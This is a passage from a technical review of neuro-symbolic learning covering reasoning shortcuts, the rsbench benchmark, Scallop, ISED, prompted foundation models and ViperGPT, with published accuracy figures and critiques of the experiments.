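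Training on several tasks that share concepts has a similar effect, because the network has to satisfy all the rules at once. A car trained on both ordinary and emergency driving could still learn any of the four maps that satisfy both rules. All four report a red light alone correctly. They differ only in whether they report a pedestrian alone, and a pedestrian at a red light, as "pedestrian" or as "both", and settling that would take another task. The choice of tasks matters. Marconato and colleagues show that learning the sum and the product of two digits can remove every shortcut in a small example, while learning the sum and which digit is larger leaves some. Every extra task also needs its own labels.

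Gaps in the data have the opposite effect. If no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, nothing constrains how the network labels that situation, and the number of acceptable maps rises from 27 to 36. A few more examples can be enough to fill a gap. A system that learns to add digits from only 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5 could read the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 rules this out, because the first fixes the 5, the second then fixes the 3, and the original sums fix the 4 and the 2.

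The count of 27 also assumes that the network predicts both concepts from the whole image. If its prediction for red lights could depend only on the lights, and its prediction for pedestrians only on the people, only the intended map would remain. An empty road must yield "neither", so the network can't predict a pedestrian when there is none. It can then stop at a red light with no pedestrians present only by predicting a red light. In practice, this means dividing the image into objects and processing each separately, as NS-CL does. This is easy for digits, but street scenes require a detector, which makes its own mistakes.

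Even with separate processing, concepts are harder to get right than labels. Marconato and colleagues describe a guarantee for systems that apply one recogniser to each of k parts of the input. It requires that k copies of one value never give the same label as k copies of another, as in adding two digits, where 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ. The concept error is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error as the label error shrinks. For two digits, cutting the label error a hundredfold lowers the bound on the concept error only tenfold.

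The most direct change to the loss is a penalty for wrong concepts, which requires concept labels. In the published tests the review collects, this removed all shortcuts from tasks with digits and simple shapes, but not from BDD-OIA, the real dashcam images behind the driving example. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. A few labelled examples per concept, used as reference points, can do nearly as well if images of the same concept end up close together in the network's representation.

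Other methods change the loss and need no labels. One makes the system reconstruct the image from its concepts. This penalises the "all red lights" map, because the decoder would have to draw a lamp in one image and a person in another from the same concepts. It doesn't penalise the swapped names, because the decoder can learn to draw a person for "red light". Street scenes are also far harder to reconstruct than digits.

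### Networks that show their own ambiguity

Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. Ordinary predictors are usually confident about them, partly because they treat concepts as independent. For an image that means "stop", a suitably uncertain report would be "a red light or a pedestrian, equally likely". A system that treats the two as independent can't express that. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of neither, and therefore of "go", is 0.25, which training penalises. Training therefore pushes the network to become confident in one of the readings, which may be wrong.

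The bears method addresses this by training several networks, with a loss term that pushes them towards different concept predictions, and averaging their outputs. One network might label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians. The average is then uncertain about both concepts but certain about green lights, on which the networks agree. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. NeSyDM, a later method, needs only one network, which predicts the concepts step by step so that each prediction can depend on earlier ones.

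Both methods show users which reports to distrust and annotators which concepts to label first, so that fewer labels achieve the same result, but neither method corrects a concept.

### Measuring the damage: rsbench

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of tests for comparing label quality with concept quality. Its tasks cover arithmetic, logic and driving, and most come with a generator that can produce images outside the training distribution. One logic task asks whether two objects in a CLEVR-like scene share both colour and shape. If the training scenes lack some combinations, a network can consistently mistake blue cones for red pyramids, and vice versa, and still answer every question correctly.

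The suite also includes countrss, which counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It writes the requirement that every training example gets the right label as a logical formula, then counts the formula's solutions. For the rule "all three concepts are true", with every combination in the data, it finds 6 maps, including the intended one, which are the six ways to assign three names to three concepts. For XOR, which is true when an odd number of the three are true, it finds 24, because the network can also reverse the values of any two concepts without changing the answer. With a single training example, the XOR count rises to 192.

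The experiments compared five systems:

- DeepProbLog, which uses the formula above.
- Logic Tensor Networks, which use soft logic.
- A concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and computes the label as a weighted sum of them. It received a small number of concept labels.
- A plain neural network.
- A network built on CLIP.

The last two have no explicit concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted concepts from the networks' internal representations afterwards, which adds some noise. Each cell gives the F1 score for labels, then the F1 score for concepts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the system reports).

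| System | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Driving | Driving, emergency rule (labels only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-based | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

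The digit task pairs even digits only with even and odd only with odd, which leaves the sums ambiguous about the digits. DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but nearly all the digits wrong, and it predicted only about half of the ten digits. The driving images are rendered scenes that share their concepts with BDD-OIA. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow more than two million combinations, but only 16,082 training images, so labelling every combination is infeasible.

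Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks that allow shortcuts, so the table doesn't measure how common shortcuts are elsewhere. It does show that a high label score is poor evidence of good concepts. In the last column, all five systems lost accuracy under the emergency rule, but the CLIP-based network scored best despite having the worst concepts. The bottleneck model had the best concepts and the worst score, partly because a weighted sum can't express the traffic rules well. The comparison included no system with correct concepts. The ambulance example makes clear why shortcuts are dangerous when a rule changes, but these figures don't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to shortcuts.

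### When the system also learns the rule

All of this assumes that a person supplies the correct rule. A year later, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), studied systems that also have to learn the rule, and found that these can go wrong in many more ways.

Bortolotti and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A system can replace every odd digit with 1 and every even digit with 0, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair because the errors in the concepts and the rule cancel out. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it outputs −1. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000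 when the system learns it.

They also prove when this can't happen. By their definition, a system has the intended meaning if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and renaming, and its rule compensates for the renaming. Suppose the image always determines the true concepts, the concepts always determine the label, and the task has no shortcuts in which the system is certain of its concepts. Then every system that fits the data perfectly has the intended meaning, provided that mixing two concept assignments that lead to different labels makes the system less sure of its answer.

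The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On plain digit addition, which has no shortcuts when the system reads each digit separately, concept scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. On the odd-or-even task, label scores were at least 0.90, but no concept score exceeded 0.49 and the learned rules scored about as well as guessing. On a set of CLEVR-like scenes, label scores reached 0.99, but concept scores were at most 0.25. DeepProbLog's concept score there was 0.25 even though it was given the correct rule.

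To help a bottleneck model with the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues then gave it concept labels, examples of the rule (true concepts paired with the right label), or both.

| Concept labels | Examples of the rule | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

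Concept labels are a dependable remedy when the rule is fixed, but they weren't enough when the system had to learn the rule, because it could still combine correct concepts in the wrong way. Only one of the remedies that need no labels helped, and only on one measure. Training the network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image made it less likely to merge different digits. A system that has to find a rule from examples must therefore get both the concepts and the rule right, and correct answers on those examples don't guarantee either.

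### Does a pretrained model remove the problem?

A pretrained VLM learned what "pedestrian" and "red light" mean from a vast number of images with text, before the driving task existed. If the system's builder leaves the VLM unchanged, the task's answers can't alter its concepts, so this kind of shortcut can't arise. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to partly replace concept labels and training on several tasks. If the builder trains the VLM further on the task's answers, all 27 maps become possible again, although a model that starts near the intended map seems more likely to stay there.

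An unchanged VLM can still be wrong about the image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measures how often by comparing concept labels from three pretrained models with labels from human experts. The models are CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, a text-generating VLM. Each table cell gives average precision, then recall.

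| Model | Rendered 3D shapes (42 concepts) | Celebrity faces (39 concepts) | Birds (112 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did best on the birds, whose concepts include details such as the shape of the bill, and worst on simple coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered images differed too much from the pretraining data, since the words for colours and shapes must have appeared in that data many times. The task may also have been harder than it sounds, because the floor, the wall and the object each have their own colour and the model has to judge which of them is red.

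Debole and colleagues then examined concept bottleneck models that used these pretrained models in place of human concept labels, and compared them with one trained on expert labels. On the rendered shapes, a model built on CLIP's scores reached 0.96 for the final label, close to the expert-trained model's 0.99. Its concept score, which measures how well a model ranks images that have a concept above images that lack it, was 0.31, against 0.99 for the expert-trained model. Guessing would normally score 0.5, so the exact value of 0.31 is hard to interpret, but the gap is very wide. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender from the other 39 concepts, every model scored at least 0.95 for the label. The best concept score among models without expert labels was 0.51, against 0.75 for the expert-trained model.

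Some of these models get good labels from poor concepts because their concept scores carry extra information. A score labelled "young" might also reflect the name of a basketball team on a shirt. Debole and colleagues tested for this leakage by predicting the label from the concepts least related to it. The true values of those concepts should be of little use, so if the model's scores predict the label better, they must contain information beyond the concepts they name. On the faces, leakage, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for the expert-trained model and 0.99 for the one with LLaVA's labels.

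Debole and colleagues tested only models small enough to label large training sets cheaply. VLMs have improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current models. They do show that recognition can be good on one set of images and bad on another that looks easier. In 2026, Marconato and colleagues still advised caution about concepts from pretrained models. They also noted a counterpart of the reasoning shortcut in models not trained on the task. When prompted for both the concepts and a program, a model can invent badly grounded symbols and still reach the right answer.

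## Scallop against prompted models: is training the perception still worth it?

NS-CL's executor has thirteen operations, and Mao and colleagues worked out by hand how scores pass through each one. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a programming language of the same name that does this automatically for any rules a user writes, so a network can learn from the answers to almost any task that has a logic program.

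### How Scallop trains a network through rules

The network's predictions enter the program as facts with probabilities. For example, `0.70::digit_1(1)` means that the first image shows a 1 with probability 0.70. The user writes the rules in a form of Datalog, a logic language from database research. Adding two handwritten digits takes one line:

```
rel sum_2(a + b) = digit_1(a), digit_2(b)
```

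The line reads from right to left. If the first image shows a and the second shows b, the sum is a + b. Suppose the network gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Second image | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The program can derive a sum of 3 in four ways, which Scallop treats as four proofs. The proof 1 + 2 has probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, and 2 + 1 has probability 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The other two, 0 + 3 and 3 + 0, have probabilities 0.004 and 0.001. DeepProbLog would add all four and get 0.485. Scallop keeps only the k most probable proofs, which gives 0.484 for k = 3 and 0.42 for k = 1.

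Scallop tracks each probability and how much it would change if each input changed. Suppose the correct sum is 3, k = 1, and the network prefers the reading 1 + 2. Training then raises the probabilities that the first image shows a 1 and that the second shows a 2, but gives no credit to the reading 2 + 1. A small k therefore strengthens whichever reading the network already prefers, even a wrong one that happens to give the right sum.

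In return, Scallop is far faster than exact systems, which have to consider, for example, all 6,000 ways that five digits can add up to 22. On sums of four digits, Li, Huang and Naik report that DeepProbLog needs 40 days for 4,000 training examples, while Scallop took 77 seconds for 15,000 with k = 3 and 72 minutes with k = 10. A user can also choose simpler arithmetic, such as taking the smaller score for "and" and the larger for "or". This worked best on CLEVR, where the program is a 51-line interpreter for the benchmark's question language. Under one of its rules, a colour filter keeps an object if the previous step returned that object and it has the right colour. One network supplies the colours and another translates the question into steps. Li, Huang and Naik report an accuracy on CLEVR comparable to that of NS-VQA and NS-CL. On photographs, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), who introduced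 an earlier version of Scallop, reached 84.22 per cent on questions that take several steps of reasoning, ahead of two models designed for visual question answering.

Training through rules can also require far less data. In a maze game, Scallop used rules to plan a path that avoided the enemies, so its network only had to recognise what was in each cell. It won 99.4 per cent of games after 50 games of training. A neural network that learned the whole task without being given the rules of the game won 84.9 per cent after 50,000.

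### ISED: learning from a program that only runs

Scallop needs the rules in its own language. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ISED, which works with any program that returns an output, including ordinary Python code or a call to GPT-4. ISED is named for its four steps: infer, sample, estimate, descend. The paper explains them with three images that show 1, + and 2, where the only training label is the result, 3.

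1. **Infer.** The network gives each image a probability for every digit and operator.
2. **Sample.** ISED draws readings at random from those probabilities, usually 100 of them, and runs the program on each. One draw reads 7 + 2 and another 3 × 3, and both return 9.
3. **Estimate.** Each reading scores as high as its least probable symbol. The symbols in 7 + 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, so it scores 0.3, while 3 × 3 scores 0.1. The result 9 takes the higher score, 0.3.
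4. **Descend.** Because 9 is wrong, training lowers that 0.3, which makes the network less likely to see a 7 in the first image.

On handwritten formulas of up to seven symbols, ISED scored 97.34 per cent and Scallop 96.65. Sampling breaks down when there are too many possible readings. On sums of sixteen digits, ISED scored 8.13 per cent with 1,600 samples per example, while another method with better sampling scored 83.52.

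Solko-Breslin and colleagues also introduced a more realistic task, identifying a plant from a photograph of a leaf. The data have 11 species and only 330 training images. The network predicts the leaf's margin (its edge), shape and texture, and a decision tree from a plant database turns these three properties into a species. ISED identified 82.32 per cent of the leaves correctly and Scallop 81.13 per cent.

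### The same programs with a prompted model

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, asked whether this training is still worthwhile. They kept the programs but replaced the trained network with a prompted general pretrained model, which they call neuro-symbolic prompting. Mayur Naik co-authored this paper as well as Scallop and ISED, so the challenge comes from people who built the trained systems.

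The prompted models only extract symbols, and the program does the reasoning. For the sum of five digits, the model gets five labelled examples and then sees one digit at a time. For CLEVR, it gets two examples and then lists every object's position, colour, shape, material and size. Stein and colleagues tested eleven models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without further training. They ran GPT-4o on only two tasks to save money. The table shows the best trained and the best prompted system on each task, with the differences as published.

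| Task | Best trained | Best prompted | Trained minus prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5: add five handwritten digits | Scallop, 0.975 | GPT-4o, 0.860 | +0.11 |
| HWF5: evaluate a formula of three digits and two operators | Scallop, 0.966 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.710 | +0.25 |
| Leaf: name the species | ISED, 0.823 | GPT-4o, 0.509 | +0.31 |
| CLEVR: answer questions about a scene | Scallop, 0.750 | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, 0.900 | −0.15 |
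| CLUTRR: work out family relations from a text | Scallop, 0.400 | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, 0.790 | −0.39 |

Training won on three of the five tasks. Stein and colleagues nevertheless argue against it, on the grounds of compute, data and the program.

### The compute pitfall

On compute, they argue that a specialised recogniser brings diminishing returns because general models catch up as they grow. Two families of open models show the trend. The column headings give parameter counts in billions.

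| Task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 7 | Qwen 72 | InternVL 8 | InternVL 38 | InternVL 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | 0.075 | 0.595 | 0.790 | 0.540 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| HWF5 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Leaf | 0.215 | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.250 | 0.335 | 0.405 |
| CLEVR | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.900 | 0.160 | 0.730 | 0.880 |
| CLUTRR | 0.560 | 0.640 | 0.790 | 0.150 | 0.730 | 0.760 |

Bigger models usually, but not always, do better. The largest InternVL model got no formula right, although it added five digits correctly 83 per cent of the time, so it probably failed on the operators or the format of its replies. Meta's Llama scored lower on leaves as its size increased, falling from 0.255 to 0.178.

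A program that needs several symbols also magnifies small differences in recognition accuracy. If errors are independent and never cancel, GPT-4o's 0.860 on Sum5 means it reads a single digit correctly about 97 per cent of the time, and Scallop's 0.975 means 99.5 per cent. A difference of about 2.5 points in reading digits then becomes 11.5 points in sums.

Prompting's win on CLEVR depends on Scallop's low score of 0.750, far below the accuracy that Li, Huang and Naik had reported. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) lists 98.7 per cent for NS-CL and 99.7 for MDETR, a neural model trained end to end. The best prompted model beat Scallop by roughly fifteen points but would trail those two by roughly nine. ISED's result on HWF5 is equally strange, at 0.023 compared with 97.34 per cent on similar formulas in its own paper. It doesn't affect the published gap, because Scallop did well on that task, but it suggests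 that these systems are hard to train reliably, or that the 2025 runs didn't reach the accuracy they are capable of.

The remaining task, CLUTRR, has no images. Li, Huang and Naik's CLUTRR system used RoBERTa, itself a pretrained language model from 2019, which extracted only about 85 per cent of the family relations correctly. If Stein and colleagues used the same set-up, the largest win for prompting was a large pretrained model beating a small one. No prompted model beat the best known trained system on any of the four image tasks.

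The argument also leaves out the compute needed to run the models. Scallop's digit recogniser has a few layers, whereas prompting takes five calls to a general model for each sum. Prompting mainly saves the developer's time, which may well matter more than the extra compute.

### The data pitfall

One argument against training the perception is that a network trained on one dataset picks up that dataset's quirks. Stein and colleagues tested this by adding 3 per cent random noise to the images. On HWF5, accuracy fell by 0.21 for the trained system and 0.06 for the prompted one. On Leaf, it fell by 0.11 and 0.06.

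The trained systems are clearly more fragile, but subtracting these losses from the earlier scores still leaves them ahead, at about 0.76 to 0.65 on formulas and 0.71 to 0.45 on leaves. An earlier version of the paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), tests Sum5 with increasing noise. Scallop stays ahead while the noise is slight, then falls below both Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although people can still read the digits easily. Developers can prepare a network for noise by adding noisy copies of its training images. It is harder to prepare for unforeseen changes, and there the prompted model's broad pretraining should be an advantage.

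Their individual examples are less convincing. In one, the last of five digits looks like a 1, and Gemini classified it as a 1, but the dataset's label is 2. Scallop's network predicted 2, and Stein and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the image. If the image came from the test set, though, the network had never seen it and must have learned how people in this collection write a 2. If the label is correct, Scallop read the handwriting better than Gemini did. In another example, Gemini labelled a folded leaf "oblong", which matches how it looks in the photograph, while Scallop labelled it "elliptical", which is correct for the species.

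### The program pitfall

One argument against training the perception is that training through the program can produce false symbols that lead to the right answer, which Stein and colleagues call symbol hallucination. Symbol hallucination includes the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe, as well as cases in which the program is faulty and only wrong symbols produce the expected answer.

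One CLUTRR passage is a case of a faulty program. It says that Benjamin is the uncle of Timothy, who is the grandfather of Connie, and asks how Benjamin is related to Connie. The prompted model extracted every relation correctly, but the program had no rule for such a distant relative and returned "unknown". Scallop's network reported that Benjamin was Timothy's son. That made him the brother of Connie's father, so the program answered "uncle", which the benchmark counts as correct. (He is really her great-great-uncle, but the benchmark has no such category.)

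Stein and colleagues checked how often Scallop's symbols were also right on the questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted Gemini got wrong. The share was 0.14 on CLEVR, 0.16 on Leaf and zero on CLUTRR. So when Scallop beat the prompted system, it had seldom recognised everything correctly.

These low figures may understate the quality of Scallop's concepts, because they leave out every question that both systems answered correctly. The CLEVR figure may also be very strict. In one of their examples, Scallop's network called a large blue sphere small, but the question was about a red object and the program never used the sphere. If a match requires every attribute in the scene to be right, a recogniser that gets each attribute right 95 per cent of the time would get all forty attributes of a ten-object scene right in only 13 per cent of scenes. Training through a program can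 also produce good symbols, since NS-CL learned CLEVR's object properties almost perfectly.

The leaf data have no labels for margin, shape or texture, so Stein and colleagues recruited ten people online to judge whether Scallop's labels were right. For each property, the researchers picked 15 leaves that Scallop and Gemini had labeled differently, again from cases where only Scallop had named the species correctly. The table gives the share of answers that rejected Scallop's label, along with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

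| | Margin | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rejecting Scallop's label | 58.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

These results are weak evidence that Scallop's labels were false. Random answers would reject half of the labels, participants agreed little with one another about margin and shape and hardly at all about texture, and on texture a small majority agreed with Scallop. The participants needed no knowledge of plants and spent about eight seconds on each question. The results better support another of Stein and colleagues' claims, that these properties are often impossible to make out in the photographs. If so, the decision tree needs information the image doesn't contain, and a prompted model that describes only what is visible will often name the wrong species.

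A network trained on species names can predict the right species without identifying the leaf's features correctly. The six margins, five shapes and four textures allow 120 combinations for only 11 species, so the network can learn what a lemon leaf looks like overall and report any combination that leads the tree to "lemon". The results are consistent with this. On a version of the task in which GPT-4 replaces the decision tree, ISED scored 79.95 per cent, less than four points above a plain network with no program. Such a system is useful for identifying the species, but not for finding out whether the leaf has a serrated edge. Prompting exposes a bad program, because correct symbols then give a wrong answer or none, whereas training can hide the fault by teaching the network to report incorrect symbols that give the right answer.

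### What the program adds to a prompted model

If general models can recognise objects, they might not need the program either. To test this, Stein and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the CLEVR questions in two ways. In one, it listed the objects and a program worked out the answer. In the other, it used chain-of-thought prompting, writing out its reasoning in words before answering. They sorted the questions by the length of the program needed to answer them, up to about fifteen steps. With the program, Gemini was more accurate, and its accuracy stayed steadier as the number of steps grew. The same happened on CLUTRR as the chain of family relations grew.

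This is what one would expect, because an exact executor avoids the mistakes that a model reasoning in words can make at any step. However, the comparison favours the program in one respect. The program for each question was supplied, so Gemini had to interpret the question only when it was given chain-of-thought prompts. Some of the difference may come from understanding the question rather than executing the steps. The result is also for one model, and newer models may lose less accuracy on long chains of reasoning.

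The list of objects also helps explain errors, as NS-CL's trace does. When the prompted system gave the wrong material for a green cylinder, the list showed that Gemini had misrecognised the cylinder. A written chain of thought is less reliable for this, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### Where training still has a place

Stein and colleagues accept that prompting won't work in specialised fields that pretraining hardly covers. For these they recommend fine-tuning a pretrained model, which takes much less data than training a network from scratch, and they expect fine-tuning to beat prompting in many other cases too. Fine-tuning can bring the pitfalls back, but a capable starting model should reduce them. Stein and colleagues also see a use for small specialised models, perhaps compressed from larger ones, on devices with little computing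 power. *The role of foundation models in neuro-symbolic learning and reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) had already explored an approach between prompting and training from scratch, using what a pretrained model knows to reduce the labelling a neuro-symbolic system needs.

More recent work supports the exception for specialised fields. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a medical case, a concept model trained with only 1 per cent of the labels coped significantly better with a distribution shift than DINOv2, a vision model that Meta pretrained on images alone. The concept model learned its concepts from the labels, separately from the reasoning, so the reasoning program couldn't distort them. But DINOv2 can't follow a written prompt, so the result doesn't show how a text-generating model would have done.

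Nobody appears to have repeated Stein and colleagues' comparison using 2026 models. Their prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably close much of the gap on digits and formulas, where the images contain everything the program needs. Better recognition can't close the gap on leaves if the photographs don't show the properties the tree uses. That task needs a different program or different symbols. Stein and colleagues regard choosing the symbols and the program as the main remaining problem, since people supplied both for all five tasks. In the one CLEVR example they show of ChatGPT writing its own code, the code was wrong.

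## ViperGPT: a language model writes the program

People wrote the programs for all five of Stein and colleagues' tasks. NS-CL learned to write its own, but only in a small fixed language. In late 2022 and 2023, two systems instead used a large language model that had already learned to program from code on the internet. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which uses OpenAI's GPT-3. A few months later, *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) presented a system of the same name that uses Codex, a related model specialised in code. Neither system trains anything for the task, so neither faces the difficulty of learning concepts through Python programs.

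### What the language model receives

VisProg shows GPT-3 pairs of instructions and matching programs, followed by a new question, and GPT-3 writes a program for it. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules, such as a detector, a question-answering model or a cropping routine, and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. An interpreter runs the lines in order. To find which side of some people in helmets a small truck is on, VisProg locates the people, crops the image to the area on one side of them, and checks that area for a small truck. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 example programs by hand for GQA, and each prompt contained at most 24 of them.

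ViperGPT gives Codex a list of Python functions with a short description of each, a few examples of use, and the types of their inputs and outputs. Codex doesn't see the code inside the functions, which call pretrained models:

| Function | What it returns | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | a list of image patches, one for each object with a given name | GLIP, an object detector |
| `exists` | whether the image contains such an object | GLIP |
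| `verify_property` | whether an object has a property, such as "wood" | X-VLM, a scoring model |
| `compute_depth` | how far away the patch is, relative to the rest of the image | MiDaS, a depth estimator |
| `simple_query` | an answer in words to a simple question about a patch | BLIP-2, a text-generating VLM |
| `llm_query` | an answer from general knowledge, without the image | GPT-3 |

Everything else is ordinary Python, so a program can loop, sort, compare and calculate. The vocabulary is open, because `find` accepts any short noun phrase. CLEVR's language could not express a question about a wooden table, but a ViperGPT program can pass "table" and "wood" to a function as text.

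Both language models write the whole program without seeing the image, so the program has to work for whatever the image contains.

### One program and one missed muffin

Surís and colleagues use a photograph of children and muffins to ask how many muffins each child can have if the split is fair. With shorter names, the program Codex wrote is:

```
def answer(image):
    picture = ImagePatch(image)
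    muffins = picture.find("muffin")
    kids = picture.find("kid")
    return len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

The detector runs twice and returns eight muffins and two children. `len` counts each list, and `//` divides the number of muffins by the number of children and rounds down, which gives 4. Codex translated a fair split into division, and Python did the arithmetic.

The lists contain objects, with no scores attached. NS-CL's soft mask would keep a doubtful muffin at 0.4, but here the detector either returns the muffin or leaves it out, and the program can't recover one that is missing:

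| What the detector returns | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 muffins, 2 children (correct) | 8 // 2 | 4 |
| 7 muffins, 2 children | 7 // 2 | 3 |
| 8 muffins, 1 child | 8 // 1 | 8 |
| 8 muffins, no children | 8 // 0 | none, because the program crashes |

Some errors do no harm. If there had been nine muffins, missing one would still have given 4.

Another of Surís and colleagues' programs can fail without crashing, so the user sees no sign of the error. Asked whether there are water bottles to the right of the wooden bookcase, the program finds the bookcases, checks each for wood, and compares the horizontal positions of bookcase and bottle. In their photograph the bottle is at 608.5 and the bookcase at 239, so the answer is "yes". If the detector missed the bookcase, the program would have no bookcases to check and would reach its last line, which returns "no". The user would get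 the same answer for a photograph with a bookcase and no bottles.

A person who looks at the intermediate values would notice the empty list. Gupta and Kembhavi checked VisProg's traces this way, by hand, for about 100 examples from each task. On GQA the most common cause of error was a wrong program, which affected 16 per cent of the examples. On a test about pairs of photographs the most common cause was the question-answering model, and they estimate that a better one could improve accuracy by up to 24 per cent. A system that writes its own programs can thus make program errors as well as the recognition errors that held NS-CL back on GQA.

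### The scores at the time

The table gives accuracy on GQA and on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, for systems trained on neither.

| System | GQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| Flamingo (a VLM from DeepMind) | – | 50.6 |
| ViperGPT | 48.1 | 51.9 |

One OK-VQA question is what the real version of a toy does in winter. BLIP-2's answer was "ski". ViperGPT's program used BLIP-2 to identify the toy as a bear, passed that to GPT-3, and returned "hibernate".

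The scores were good for systems without training, but the best model trained on GQA reached 72.1. VisProg's lead was smaller still. On a subset of GQA, it scored 50.5 with a majority vote over five runs, against 47.8 for the question-answering model it used as a module. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2.

### Where the gain came from

BLIP-2, one of ViperGPT's modules, can also answer questions by itself, so it is hard to tell from the published scores what the program contributes. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) ran a controlled comparison of ViperGPT and BLIP-2 alone in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*.

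Surís and colleagues chose a different set of modules for each benchmark, adding `llm_query` for OK-VQA, for example. Khandelwal and colleagues gave ViperGPT the full set every time, as one would for a general-purpose system. Its lead over BLIP-2 then shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1 on GQA, and on OK-VQA it went from 11.1 points ahead to 3.6 points behind.

The starting figure of 8.7 is probably too high. When Khandelwal and colleagues ran BLIP-2 with ViperGPT's settings, it scored about 3 points lower on GQA and 5 lower on OK-VQA than in the published comparison. ViperGPT's average lead in that comparison was only 4.7 points. They couldn't reproduce ViperGPT exactly because the prompts written for each task weren't public, so some of the drop may come from the missing prompts and not from the choice of modules. Either way, the advantage depended on adapting the system to each benchmark.

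They then tested ViperGPT with parts removed. One version had no BLIP-2, and another had BLIP-2 as its only module. A third system wrote no programs and instead broke questions down in plain English. The first four columns below are for answers in the system's own words, and the last two are for multiple choice. VQAv2 contains mostly simple questions about photographs, A-OKVQA has questions that need common sense, and ScienceQA contains school science questions.

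| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, choices | ScienceQA, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
| Plain-language steps | 57.8 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

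For the first four columns, a language model judged whether each answer was right. The benchmarks' usual scoring compares wording, so it rejects "riding a horse" when the reference answer is "horseback riding". A manual check found that the language model was right in 93 per cent of the cases where the two methods disagreed.

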